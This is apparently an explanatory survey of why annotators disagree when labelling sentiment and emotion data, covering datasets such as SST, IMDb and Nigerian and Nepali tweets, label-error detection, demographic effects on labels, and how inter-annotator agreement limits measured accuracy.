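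Averaging can label a text neutral when readers took opposite sides on it. In *Sentiment Analysis*, Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) object to this practice in a tweet dataset from SemEval 2017, a shared competition for language researchers. The dataset's makers averaged the labels whenever fewer than three of five annotators agreed. A tweet that two annotators found strongly negative, two strongly positive and one neutral would be labelled neutral, although four of the five saw strong feeling in it.

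Some of SST's neutral sentences don't fit any of these descriptions. "Barely gets off the ground" got five negative votes from the new readers, and a fragment recommending a film "for its spasms of absurdist humor" got five positive ones. Both come from a random sample of neutral sentences that changed label. The averages alone don't show whether SST's original readers disagreed about them or all rated them near the middle.

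Classifiers also have trouble with the neutral category. Potts and colleagues trained one on several review collections, including SST and their own dataset, DynaSent. On SST's test sentences, its F1 score was 0.89 for positive, 0.84 for negative and only 0.45 for neutral. On DynaSent's test sentences from Yelp, it scored 0.84 for neutral, slightly higher than for positive or negative. They take this as a sign that DynaSent's neutral category is more coherent, which seems right, but part of the difference must come from the choice of test sentences, because DynaSent's test set includes only sentences on which at least four of five workers agreed, while SST's has no such filter.

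Mixed sentences are hard to label even when a dataset has no neutral class. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), language models matched the existing labels on 92% to 95% of a sample of film-review statements, and most of the mismatches contained both praise and criticism. For example, "light, cute and forgettable" was labelled positive, but glm-5.1 and gpt-5.4-mini called it negative because they gave "forgettable" more weight than the mild compliments. The paper attributes the positive label to a human annotator, though the labels of Cornell's snippets come from the Rotten Tomatoes verdict on the whole review.

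### Disputed tweets and the "complicated" label

One remedy for disagreement is to give annotators a separate label for mixed or ambiguous texts, as Kenyon-Dean and colleagues did with tweets. Their main concern was that researchers often discard disputed texts. Most studies that use a well-known set of tweets about the 2008 Obama–McCain debate drop the 1,087 of 3,238 tweets (33.6%) on which fewer than two thirds of the annotators agreed. Another set, STS-Gold, excludes 794 of 3,000 tweets (26.5%) because its three annotators were not unanimous.

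A test that leaves out the disputed tweets measures performance on an easier task than the one a program will face with new tweets. There is no way to tell in advance which of those people would dispute, so the program has to label them all.

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues built a dataset of 7,026 tweets and kept all of them. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet as objective (expressing no sentiment), positive, negative or complicated (expressing ambiguous or mixed sentiment). Workers had to get eight of ten test questions right to begin, and the researchers kept only those who stayed above 80% on further hidden questions.

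| Votes for the most common label | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 2,415 | 34.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 2,090 | 29.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 1,968 | 28.0% |
| 2 of 5 at most | 553 | 7.9% |

Discarding every tweet without a majority would have removed 8% of the data, and requiring four matching votes would have removed 36%. Objective tweets make up 78% of the unanimous group but only 50% of those with a bare majority of three, so a strict filter removes opinionated tweets more often than objective ones.

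The "complicated" label did not work as the researchers had hoped. A majority chose it for only 62 tweets, and four or more annotators chose it for only 13 of those. The only unanimous case was a tweet from someone who found the iPhone 6s hard to use but liked it anyway. On the 553 disputed tweets, annotators mostly didn't agree that the tweet was ambiguous. For example, "i am really missing the food my family makes rn" got two positive votes, two negative and one objective. All three readings are sensible, and a reader who settles on one may never notice the others.

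The screening may have discouraged people from using the "complicated" label. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues tried including complicated tweets among the test questions, but good annotators protested, so they tested only the other three labels. Still, STS-Gold had a similar result with an "other" label for tweets that were hard to decide. Its three annotators all chose that label for four tweets and disagreed on 794.

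Kenyon-Dean and colleagues then ran two experiments with a logistic regression classifier, a fairly simple model, using word counts, word embeddings and scores from a sentiment dictionary as inputs. In the first, they removed the 615 complicated or disputed tweets and tested the classifier separately at each level of agreement. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three remaining labels, so that the large objective class would not dominate the score.

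| Tested on tweets with | Trained on all levels | Trained on the same level only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 votes | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 4 of 5 votes | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 5 of 5 votes | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The drop doesn't quite establish Kenyon-Dean and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement can't simply be human error and that disputed tweets are different in kind. If careless workers had caused the three-to-two splits, more of the majority labels in that group would be wrong, and the classifier would score lower there as well. The results are better evidence about the effects of filtering. A researcher who kept only unanimous tweets would report 0.80 for a classifier that scores 0.53 on tweets with a bare majority. The less certain tweets didn't seem to hurt training, since the classifier did slightly better on unanimous tweets when trained on all three levels of agreement, although it also had more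 training data.

The second experiment restored the 615 tweets as a fourth class, "complicated". The classifier's F1 on that class was 0.16, compared with 0.79 for objective, 0.60 for positive and 0.50 for negative. A stronger model would probably do better, but the class itself is awkward because about nine tenths of its tweets were included when annotators disagreed, for whatever reason, and only the other tenth were judged complicated by a majority.

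Annotators of Nigerian tweets also disagreed about which ones had mixed sentiment. For *NaijaSenti*, Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues (2022) collected around 30,000 tweets in each of four languages and had three native speakers label each tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Their example of a mixed text is "I love an IPhone 10, but its camera is bad". Some annotators labelled such tweets mixed, and others chose whichever sentiment seemed stronger. Kappa ranged from 0.02 in Igbo to 0.30 in Hausa for the mixed label, and from 0.35 to 0.63 for the positive label.

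### Kappa values for sentiment data

Kappas for whole datasets mostly fall between about 0.3 and 0.7. With more than two annotators, researchers usually report Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same correction for chance to any number of people.

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators per text | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and colleagues, round 1 | Yelp sentences | 5 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Potts and colleagues, round 2 | Sentences that crowdworkers wrote to fool a model | 5 | 4 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
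| Muhammad and colleagues | Tweets in four Nigerian languages | 3 | 5 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Muhammad and colleagues, adjusted | Same, fewer tweets | 3 | 3 | 0.46 to 0.61 |

DynaSent's values are the highest here, but they apply only to its development and test sets, where at least four of five workers agreed on every sentence. Kappa can still be well below 1 in such a selection, because only 6 of the 10 possible pairs of labels match when four workers agree and one doesn't. If the three labels were equally common, a third of pairs would match by chance, so a dataset made up entirely of four-to-one votes would have a kappa of (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.40. By the same reasoning, a kappa of 0.62 implies that the workers were unanimous on a little over a third of the sentences.

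In the Nigerian data, part of the rise in agreement from five labels to three comes from how Muhammad and colleagues adjusted the annotations. They dropped tweets that didn't have at least two positive, negative or neutral votes. If two annotators agreed on one of these labels and the third had chosen mixed or indeterminate, the researchers changed the third vote to match.

Kappas from different datasets also need careful comparison because kappa depends on how common each label is. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists sentiment data in Amharic and Moroccan Arabic, each with three annotators per text. All three agreed on 64% of the Amharic texts and 52% of the Moroccan ones, but the kappas are almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.53. Two thirds of the Amharic texts are negative, so annotators would agree on many of them by chance.

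Kappa in its usual form is also limited because it gives a disagreement between "positive" and "strongly positive" the same weight as one between "positive" and "negative", even though for sentiment the kind of disagreement matters at least as much as the amount.

### Strength, neutrality and opposite polarity

*NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) reports disagreements in enough detail to distinguish different kinds. Two annotators labelled 5,614 sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists, without seeing each other's answers. They judged the sentiment the writer expressed, using five labels from strongly negative to strongly positive, plus "don't know". Both annotators gave a sentiment label to 4,943 of the sentences.

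| Comparison of the two annotators | Result |
|---|---|
| Same label out of five | 49.5% |
| At most one step apart | 95.6% |
| Same label out of three (positive, neutral, negative) | 65.5% |
| Opposite polarity | 2.4% |
| Kappa, five labels | 0.29 |
| Kappa, three labels | 0.47 |

The two readers had a kappa of 0.29, but they chose opposite polarities on only about 120 sentences. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can treat near misses as less serious than reversals, was 0.63 on the same five labels.

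Many of the small disagreements come from the annotators' different habits in using the labels. One annotator used "neutral" for 45% of the sentences and the other for 29.5%. Of the 1,934 sentences that one annotator called positive, the other called 47% neutral. One also used "strongly positive" for 13.1% of sentences, compared with 3.7% for the other.

The 2.4% figure slightly overstates agreement on direction, because a sentence can't count as a reversal if either annotator called it neutral. Judging from the published percentages, both annotators chose positive or negative for roughly 2,300 sentences, and they disagreed about the direction of only about 5% of these.

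Baral and colleagues dropped the sentences whose polarity the annotators disagreed about, including those that one annotator called neutral and another called positive or negative. They also dropped sentences marked "don't know". These made up 42% of the original 5,614 sentences. They acknowledge that the remaining benchmark is easier than the full set. They count both labels as correct where the annotators differed only about how strong the sentiment was.

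Two annotators are too few to show that this pattern is general. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) used a much larger dataset of over 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages, some of them labelled twice. Among 12,214 English tweets each labelled by two different people, the labels matched on 67.5% and had opposite polarity on 3.4%.

Readers are better at telling positive from negative than at telling either from neutral, so opposite labels are not rare simply because many tweets are neutral. If annotators had assigned labels at random, in the proportions of the English dataset as a whole, they would have chosen opposite polarities on about 15% of the tweets and disagreed about whether a tweet was neutral or polar on about 50%. The actual figures were 3.4% and 29%. Opposite labels therefore occurred at less than a quarter of their chance rate,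 while disagreements involving neutral occurred at about three fifths of theirs.

People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier labels. When the same person labelled an English tweet twice, the labels matched only 78.2% of the time and were opposite 2.7% of the time. Opposite labels were nearly as common as when two different people labelled the same tweet.

In *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Takala and colleagues, 2013), 16 people with business training judged 150 sentences of financial news from an investor's point of view. On average, pairs of annotators agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive from negative sentences and 94.2% when separating negative from neutral, but only 75.2% when separating positive from neutral. Malo and colleagues attribute this lower agreement to "company glitter", the upbeat language in which firms describe ordinary events. Some annotators took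 it as good news, while others ignored it.

Which labels annotators confuse most often depends on the kind of text. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that in Setswana political discourse they most often confused negative with neutral, because speakers often criticize indirectly, in sentences that can read as statements of fact.

Opposite labels are fairly common in some datasets. Mozetič and colleagues collected Spanish tweets for which two annotators chose opposite polarities 17% of the time. When the same annotator labelled a tweet twice, the two labels were opposite 10% of the time. Mozetič and colleagues attributed this to poor annotators.

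*Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) covers Arabic tweets on three public issues in Saudi Arabia: women driving, electric cars and a new school calendar. Three annotators agreed fully on the sentiment of 54% of the 996 tweets, with a kappa of 0.49. Poor annotation is a less obvious explanation for the disagreement here. About 68% of the disagreements were between neutral and a positive or negative label. If the rest were between positive and negative, and if the percentages count tweets, about 15% of all tweets had at least one annotator on each side. That share is high, even allowing for the fact that three annotators have more chances to disagree than two. Agreement was lowest on women driving, with a kappa of 0.35.

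Film reviews seem to be at the easier end of this range. Among the SST sentences that both the original and the new readers found polar, the two groups chose the same direction for 726 of 733, or 99%. They disagreed far more often about whether a sentence was polar. Disagreement should therefore affect SST-5 much more than SST-2, because programs must recognize neutral sentences and grade strength in SST-5 but only identify the direction in SST-2.

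## Labelling mistakes, ambiguous texts and differences between readers

Readers can label the same sentence differently for at least three reasons. One of them may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a "not" or clicking the wrong button. The text may be ambiguous, so that a careful reader could defend either label. Or the readers may differ in a lasting way, for example in taste or in how much praise they need before they call a sentence positive. Researchers should correct mistakes, but if they also correct the other disagreements, they throw away information about the text or its readers.

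Mistakes, ambiguous texts and differences between readers should each leave different evidence. An annotator who made a mistake would retract the label after rereading the text under the same instructions. An annotator who labelled an ambiguous text would stand by the label but could usually see the case for the other one, and might choose it on another day. If the disagreement came from a lasting difference between readers, the same people would disagree in the same direction across many texts. Researchers can apply these tests only if they go back to their annotators or have enough labels from each person to see a pattern, and SST's released averages don't allow them to do either.

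### A misread sentence, a sarcastic one and a matter of taste

"Not one of the jokes falls flat" is praise, but a hurried annotator might notice only "falls flat" and mistakenly choose "negative". On a second reading, the annotator would presumably correct the label.

"I love morning classes", written by someone who hates them, is harder to classify. An annotator who labelled it "positive" would probably change the label on learning what the writer meant, but rereading the sentence wouldn't help, because nothing in it points to irony. The text supports two readings, and the annotator chose the one the writer didn't intend. If the sentence continued "especially at 6 a.m. in the snow", most people would notice the irony, and missing it would be a mistake. Whether missed irony counts as a mistake therefore depends on how much evidence of it the text contains.

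Readers' own taste matters in how they label "Nothing is sacred in this gut-buster", the SST sentence on which five new readers split three to two. Someone who enjoys tasteless comedy may take it as a recommendation, and someone who doesn't may take it as a warning. Neither would retract their judgement, and some philosophers would say that neither is wrong. But if the instructions ask what the critic thought, both readers should set their own taste aside, and "gut-buster" suggests that the critic laughed. The label "negative" could then be a mistake, although it would be reasonable if the instructions asked how the sentence strikes the reader.

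The distinction between mistakes, ambiguity and differences between readers depends on what the researcher asked. These sources of disagreement can also combine, because taste has more influence on how people label an ambiguous text. The distinction is still useful because a dataset full of mistakes needs better annotators, but even the best annotators would disagree about ambiguous texts.

### Suspect labels in the IMDb test set

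The best-known search for mistakes in IMDb's labels is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined ten widely used datasets, including the 25,000 reviews of the IMDb test set. Rereading every review by hand would have been expensive, so a program first picked out the most suspicious labels using a method called confident learning.

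They first trained a classifier to estimate how likely each review was to be positive or negative. They arranged the training so that no estimate for a review relied on that review's own label. From these estimates they worked out how many labels in the whole set were probably wrong. Then they ranked the reviews by a margin:

margin = p(given label) − p(most likely other label)

If a review has the label "positive" and the classifier gives it a 5% chance of being positive and a 95% chance of being negative, the margin is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. The researchers estimated the number of label errors and flagged that many reviews, starting with the lowest margins. For IMDb, they flagged 1,310 reviews, or 5.2% of the test set.

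Confident learning assumes that the risk of a wrong label depends only on a text's true class. That is doubtful for film reviews, where a lukewarm or mixed review is surely more likely to be mislabelled than a rave. The assumption affected only which reviews the program flagged, though, because people made the final decision.

Northcutt and colleagues had five Mechanical Turk workers judge each flagged review. A label counted as an error unless at least three of the five agreed with it. The workers upheld 585 labels, and the other 725 give the published error rate of 2.9%.

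Under this rule, a label counts as an error when people can't agree on an answer. Suppose a review labelled "positive" gets two votes for positive, two for negative and one for neutral. The label counts as an error because only two of the five people chose it, even though nobody has shown that it is wrong. Of the 725 errors, 552 (76%) were like this, with no majority for any answer. A majority agreed on a different label for only 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the test set.

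The 2.9% could also be too low, since nobody checked the 23,690 reviews that the program had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues did have experts check a sample of unflagged pictures from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the experts found something wrong with 16% of the labels. This raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from about 6% to about 20%. The result shows how much a program of this kind can miss, but photographs sorted into 1,000 classes are too different from film reviews to assume it missed as much in the reviews.

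The study's findings about model rankings also come only from pictures, in the datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Correcting or removing the bad labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but on the mislabelled pictures alone the order nearly reversed. The large model NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. One explanation the researchers offer is that large models learn the systematic mistakes in the labels, so smaller models could perform better on a test set with more mislabelled pictures. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of correctable errors rose from about 3% to 9%.

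The reversal would mean less in sentiment data. With 1,000 classes, a model that misses the original label can easily miss the corrected one too, but with only "positive" and "negative", a model that misses one must match the other. The models' ranking on the mislabelled reviews would therefore reverse automatically, whatever they had learned. If 173 of 25,000 labels change, no model's accuracy can move by more than 0.7 percentage points, so the overall ranking can change only between models with nearly equal scores.

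### A second check of the same reviews

The workers who checked the labels can also make mistakes. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) reports that when the same procedure was tried, some workers spent implausibly little time on the reviews and often disagreed with both experts and other workers. The researchers added four conditions to keep out careless or dishonest workers, then had the 1,310 flagged IMDb reviews judged again. As before, five people decided whether each review was positive, negative, neutral or off-topic.

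Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.131, not far above chance, to 0.464. The number of reviews without a majority fell by 35%, from 552 to 358.

| Result of the first check | Second check: majority for another label | Second check: no majority | Second check: original label upheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority for another label | 105 | 44 | 24 | 173 |
| No majority | 75 | 252 | 225 | 552 |
| Original label upheld | 3 | 62 | 520 | 585 |
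| Total | 183 | 358 | 769 | 1,310 |

By the rule that Northcutt and colleagues used, the flagged reviews now contain 541 errors instead of 725, which lowers the estimated error rate for the test set from 2.9% to 2.2%. Much of the apparent problem with IMDb's labels came from the people checking them. Most of the second group of workers accepted the label for 225 of the 552 reviews that had split the first group.

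The number of clear errors rose slightly, from 173 to 183, but only 105 reviews had a majority for another label both times. The second group upheld the original label for 24 of the 173 reviews that the first group would have relabelled, so correcting the test set after the first check would have introduced some new mistakes.

Workers in both groups disagreed among themselves about another 252 reviews. Because using better workers didn't resolve the disagreement, these reviews are the strongest candidates for ambiguous texts in this data. Some probably contain nearly equal amounts of praise and criticism.

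Careful checking can reveal more labelling errors as well as confirm more labels. Chong and colleagues also repeated the check on 1,000 flagged Amazon reviews, where kappa in the first check had been only 0.014. Careless votes had hidden both sound labels and real mistakes, so when split votes fell from 430 to 153, upheld labels rose from 268 to 490 and clear errors from 302 to 357.

The lower figure of 2.2% covers only the list that Northcutt and colleagues' program produced, and a better program finds more errors. Chong and colleagues trained language models on the IMDb training reviews and ranked the test reviews by the probability the models gave to the official label, lowest first. By the same rule, 69% of the top-ranked reviews were errors, compared with 41% of the original list. If the two lists were equally long, the new one contained about 900 errors, or 3.6% of the test set. That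 total again includes reviews on which people were merely divided. Chong and colleagues warn against using this method to clean a benchmark for comparing different types of models, because it could favour models similar to the one used for cleaning.

Their data also suggest why no program can find all the mistakes by itself. Artificial errors, which researchers make by switching labels at random, stand out because a model gives them very low probabilities. The probabilities for real errors overlap more with those for correctly labelled reviews. A model can give a label a low probability because the label is wrong or because the review is hard to judge, and the probability alone doesn't distinguish the two.

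Both checks compare IMDb's labels with readers' judgements, but the labels record the reviewers' own ratings. Five readers can establish that a review sounds negative, but not that its author gave the film 4 or less. Chong and colleagues print two reviews whose labels workers rejected. One is labelled positive but calls the film a disappointment and concludes, "So the form was good, but the content pretty horrible." The other is labelled negative but ends, "Definitely would recommend."

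Perhaps these reviewers clicked the wrong star or thought that 1 was the best rating. If so, they would retract their ratings, and the labels are mistakes. But the first reviewer, who praises the production and the soundtrack, might have given the film a 7 on purpose. The label would then be correct by IMDb's definition, even though it misdescribes the text. Only the reviewers could say whether they meant their ratings, and nobody asked them. The 183 clear errors are therefore best understood as reviews whose text conflicts with their label, and an unknown share of them are label errors in the strict sense.

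### Asking annotators for their reasons

A more direct way to tell mistakes from reasonable disagreement is to ask annotators why they chose a label and whether they still accept it. The best example comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. One person might say that "A man is giving a concert" follows from "A man is playing a guitar on a stage", and another might object that he could be rehearsing.

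Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used such sentence pairs to build VariErr ("variation versus error"). Annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote a reason for each label, 1,933 reasons in all. In a second round, they judged whether each reason, including their own, supported its label. A label counted as an error if its annotator now rejected the reason they had given, and as legitimate variation if they still accepted it, even when nobody else had chosen that label.

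The method would suit sentiment well. If two annotators disagreed about "Light, cute and forgettable" and each still accepted their own reasons a few weeks later, neither label would be a mistake. A third annotator who chose "positive" after misreading "forgettable" as "unforgettable" would presumably withdraw the label.

Annotators' reactions to each other's reasons could distinguish ambiguous sentences from lasting differences between readers. If the first two annotators accept each other's reasons, the sentence probably supports both labels. If each accepts only their own, the disagreement more likely comes from the annotators. The test can fail because people can defend a careless answer out of pride or invent a good reason for it afterwards. Writing reasons also slows annotators down, so they may make fewer mistakes than workers who only click a button.

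Another approach is to collect many more judgements of each text. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, had about 50 people rate each of roughly 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale. If each pair had one right answer and people only missed it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single cluster around that answer. For about a fifth of the pairs, two clusters described the ratings better than one. The disagreement persisted when they collected more ratings and when they showed raters more context.

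This is good evidence that carelessness alone doesn't explain disagreement. It is weaker evidence about what does explain it, because ratings can form two clusters either when a text has two readings or when two types of people read it. SST has three ratings per phrase, which is far too few to look for clusters. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 could come from two clusters or from one wide cluster.

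### What one agreement figure can hide

Even a full set of ratings can leave the nature of a disagreement unclear. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) looked for different patterns behind similar levels of agreement in three datasets of texts labelled for emotion. One covers 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, and its three annotators could each choose up to three emotions per passage.

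Two of these annotators labelled most of the book. They gave the same emotion first in 42% of passages and had at least one emotion in common in 62%. In about a third of the passages where their first emotions differed, they therefore still had an emotion in common.

The two annotators' remaining differences followed patterns. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. Each also combined anger and disgust in a single answer more often than chance would predict, so the two emotions seem to have fitted the same passages. When one chose fear, the other chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as usual, but each combined these two emotions less often than chance would predict, so the annotators apparently treated them as competing readings. The first pattern resembles a mixed review, which is both positive and negative, and the second resembles an ambiguous review,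 which is either positive or negative depending on how the reader interprets it.

The third annotator named an emotion in only 184 passages. This annotator's agreement with one of the others was an F1 of 0.08 over the whole book but 0.39 on those passages, so most of the apparent disagreement came from blanks. The two annotators who named emotions more often also agreed better with each other on the 184 passages (0.49, compared with 0.38 over the whole book), which suggests that the third had picked out easier ones. Recording a blank as "no emotion" overstates disagreement, because a blank is neither a mistake nor a different reading.

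The other two datasets are larger. GoEmotions has 211,225 sets of labels from 82 people, and the researchers could compare each person with others who had judged the same texts. Some people regularly chose more emotions than others. People also differed in which emotions they combined, and someone who often chose joy and excitement together might still not choose sadness and grief together. These differences between annotators are lasting, but they concern how people use the labels at least as much as how they understand the texts. The two annotators of Nepali tweets, one of whom used "neutral" much more often, may have differed in the same way.

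In the third dataset, BRIGHTER, between 5 and 30 people rated the strength of six emotions in each text on a scale from 0 to 3. Öhman and colleagues could therefore separate disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about how strong it was. Fear scored about twice as high as anger on a measure of disagreement about presence (0.46 and 0.22). Among people who saw the emotion, disagreement about its strength varied much less from one emotion to another.

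An average, such as an SST score, can't distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. Soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label, do better but also lose information. If two of three annotators chose fear and one chose anticipation, the shares don't show whether the person who chose anticipation had also chosen fear.

Öhman and colleagues call their patterns "signatures" rather than causes because nobody asked the annotators why they answered as they did. For instance, an annotator who has just chosen anger may think of disgust more readily, which would produce the same overlap.

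### Age, gender and race

Some lasting differences between annotators might come from who they are. Researchers have mostly studied age, gender and race, because crowdwork platforms record them or annotators can easily report them.

In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) studied age bias in software rather than in annotators. They took 121 sentences about ageing from a community of older bloggers, replaced "old" with "young", and ran both versions through 15 sentiment programs. The "young" versions were 66% more likely to get a positive score, although only four of the programs individually showed a significant effect of this kind. They then trained their own classifier on tweets. When they removed all tweets containing "old" or "young" from the training data, the gap in the average probability of "positive" shrank from 0.067 to 0.006.

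They concluded that a program's score approximates the subjective opinion of the people represented in its training data. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that older and younger annotators label differently. The classifier's training labels came from emoticons in the tweets, so no annotator's age could have influenced them. The bias must have come from how people on Twitter wrote about age.

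Testing directly whether annotators' age affects their labels requires many people to label the same texts. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,034 crowdworkers in the United States and kept the answers of 886. The study used 500 short video clips of people giving opinions, mostly in reviews. Each clip was also presented as text only, sound only and picture only, and each version got about 15 ratings. The workers rated the speaker's sentiment, not their own opinion, from −3 to 3.

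Older annotators gave slightly more positive ratings, by 0.0045 points per year of age. Two people 40 years apart in age would differ by 0.18 points on average, or 3% of the scale. Gender made a difference of 0.066 points. Ethnicity had no significant effect of its own, though it interacted with gender. These effects did not differ significantly between text, sound and picture. For comparison, the typical spread among SST's three readers of one phrase seems to be about an eighth of the slider.

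Ding and colleagues put more emphasis on a larger number, which comes from scoring programs trained on the clips' original labels against new labels. They varied the weights given to annotators of different ages and genders. One program's accuracy on positive versus negative was 77.8% with the weights that best matched the original labels and 72.9% with the weights that matched them worst, a difference of 4.9 points.

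This swing is a worst case, and sampling noise probably inflates it. The researchers divided annotators into 16 groups and searched by computer for the most unfavourable weights. Each clip has about 15 ratings, or roughly one per group. Weights that favour a few groups therefore make the labels depend on very few people, which makes them noisier whoever those people are. When the weights matched the US population, the same program scored 77.0%, less than a point below its best result.

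Ding and colleagues also note that an older program beat two newer ones under the population weights, although it had scored lowest against the original labels. But the older program also came first under the most favourable weights, so the change in order seems to come mainly from replacing the original labels with new ones, not from the annotators' age or gender.

Small differences in average ratings could still produce a dataset that serves some groups badly. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) tested this in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. They used 14,071 tweets and blog texts about age that 1,481 people had labelled for the 2018 project. They reduced the labels to positive and negative, took the majority label for each text, and measured each annotator's agreement with the majority, using kappa.

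Agreement was very low for about a third of the annotators, more than 450 people, so a majority label evidently doesn't represent everyone equally. Some of these people may see the texts differently from the majority, but others may have clicked through the task without reading. Each person labelled only about 40 texts, so chance also plays a part.

Average agreement with the majority label, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group (0.26 or 0.27). A randomly chosen White annotator would agree better with the majority label than a randomly chosen Black annotator only about 55% of the time. The published test statistic implies that race accounts for less than 1% of the variation in agreement. Differences by gender and by political affiliation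 were not significant.

Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, looked more closely at gender in the same sentiment data and three other datasets. They tested whether men or women agreed better with the combined label of all other annotators, and whether people agreed better with their own gender than with the other. They found no significant difference on either question in any of the four datasets. On most tasks, annotators agreed better with the combined label of everyone than with that of their own gender. This is presumably because a larger group gives a steadier label, so the number of annotators seems to matter more than their gender.

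The researchers' one significant result was that men used "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often in the sentiment data, while women more often chose neutral or the extremes. They shuffled the annotators' genders 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. After correction for multiple tests, the probability was about 2%. But they had chosen what to test after looking at charts of the same data, which makes a significant result more likely. The difference would also have little effect on a two-class label, since "somewhat positive" and "very positive" both count as positive.

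| Study | Characteristic | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Age | Average rating, −3 to 3 | 0.0045 points higher per year (standard error 0.0013) |
| Ding and colleagues | Gender | Average rating, −3 to 3 | 0.066 points (standard error 0.032) |
| Ding and colleagues | Ethnicity | Average rating, −3 to 3 | Not significant by itself |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Race | Kappa with majority label | 0.42 for White, 0.37 for Black annotators |
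| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Politics | Kappa with majority label | 0.42 moderate, 0.40 conservative, 0.38 liberal; not significant |
| Biester and colleagues | Gender | Agreement with other annotators' combined label | Not significant |
| Biester and colleagues | Gender | Use of the two "somewhat" labels | Higher for men |

Annotators' backgrounds may matter more in other tasks. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter* describes 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people, chosen to match the US population in sex, age and race. The tasks include rating how offensive or polite a text is, and the paper reports that annotators' backgrounds play a significant role in their judgements. Biester and colleagues point out that studies that find differences often concern hate speech or racism, where some annotators belong to the group under attack. Few film reviews attack a group that their readers belong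 to.

Group membership therefore explains almost none of the variation in sentiment labels, but readers can also differ in lasting ways that don't follow age, gender or race. A taste for crude comedy would probably predict a reader's label for "Nothing is sacred in this gut-buster" better than any of those three, but none of these studies compared annotators by their tastes.

The English tweets that people labelled twice allow a rough estimate of how much lasting differences of every kind between readers could contribute to disagreement. Two different people disagreed on 32.5% of tweets, while people disagreed with their own earlier label on 21.8%. About two thirds of the disagreement would therefore remain if the same person gave both labels, and this part must come from mistakes, ambiguous tweets or changes of mind. The true share may be higher, because some people probably remembered their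 first answer and repeated it.

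## What disagreement implies for the highest possible accuracy

Mistakes, ambiguous texts and lasting differences between readers all lower a program's score when researchers mark it against readers' labels. Researchers often estimate by how much from how often annotators agree. Their argument has two premises: people agree with each other on only a certain share of texts, say 80%, and no program can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If both are true, 80% is the highest accuracy a program can reach.

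Ranco, Aleksovski and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns*, applied this argument to tweets about 30 large American companies. Ten financial experts labelled over 100,000 tweets negative, neutral or positive. Of these, 6,143 were each labelled by two different experts, who agreed 77.1% of the time. A classifier trained on the tweets matched the experts' labels 76.0% of the time, and the researchers concluded that it needed no further work, because most apparent improvements would come from overfitting the training data. Mozetič and colleagues, a group that includes two of the same researchers, later studied 1.6 million tweets, and their main hypothesis was that agreement between labellers limits the accuracy a classifier can reach.

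A program can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if the measured rate of agreement between people is accurate.

### Why a model can beat the agreement between readers

Suppose that a share p of all readers would call a sentence positive and the rest would call it negative, with p at least 0.5. Two readers picked at random agree if both say "positive" or both say "negative", which happens with probability

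p² + (1 − p)²

A model that always answers "positive" matches a random reader with probability p. Its advantage over a second reader is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

If a proportion p of readers choose the majority label for a text, a model that always predicts that label matches a randomly chosen reader at least as often as a second reader does. The two rates are equal when readers are unanimous or evenly split. The gap is largest at p = 0.75, where the model matches a reader 75% of the time and a second reader does so only 62.5% of the time. The gap arises because two readers disagree whenever exactly one of them chooses the minority label, while the model disagrees with a reader only when that reader chooses it.

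The model is even more accurate against a majority vote, because the other readers often outvote a single dissenter. The majority vote of three readers matches the more common label with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), and that of five readers matches it with probability p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

| Share of readers who choose the commoner label | Two readers agree | Model matches one reader | Model matches a majority of three | Model matches a majority of five |
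|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

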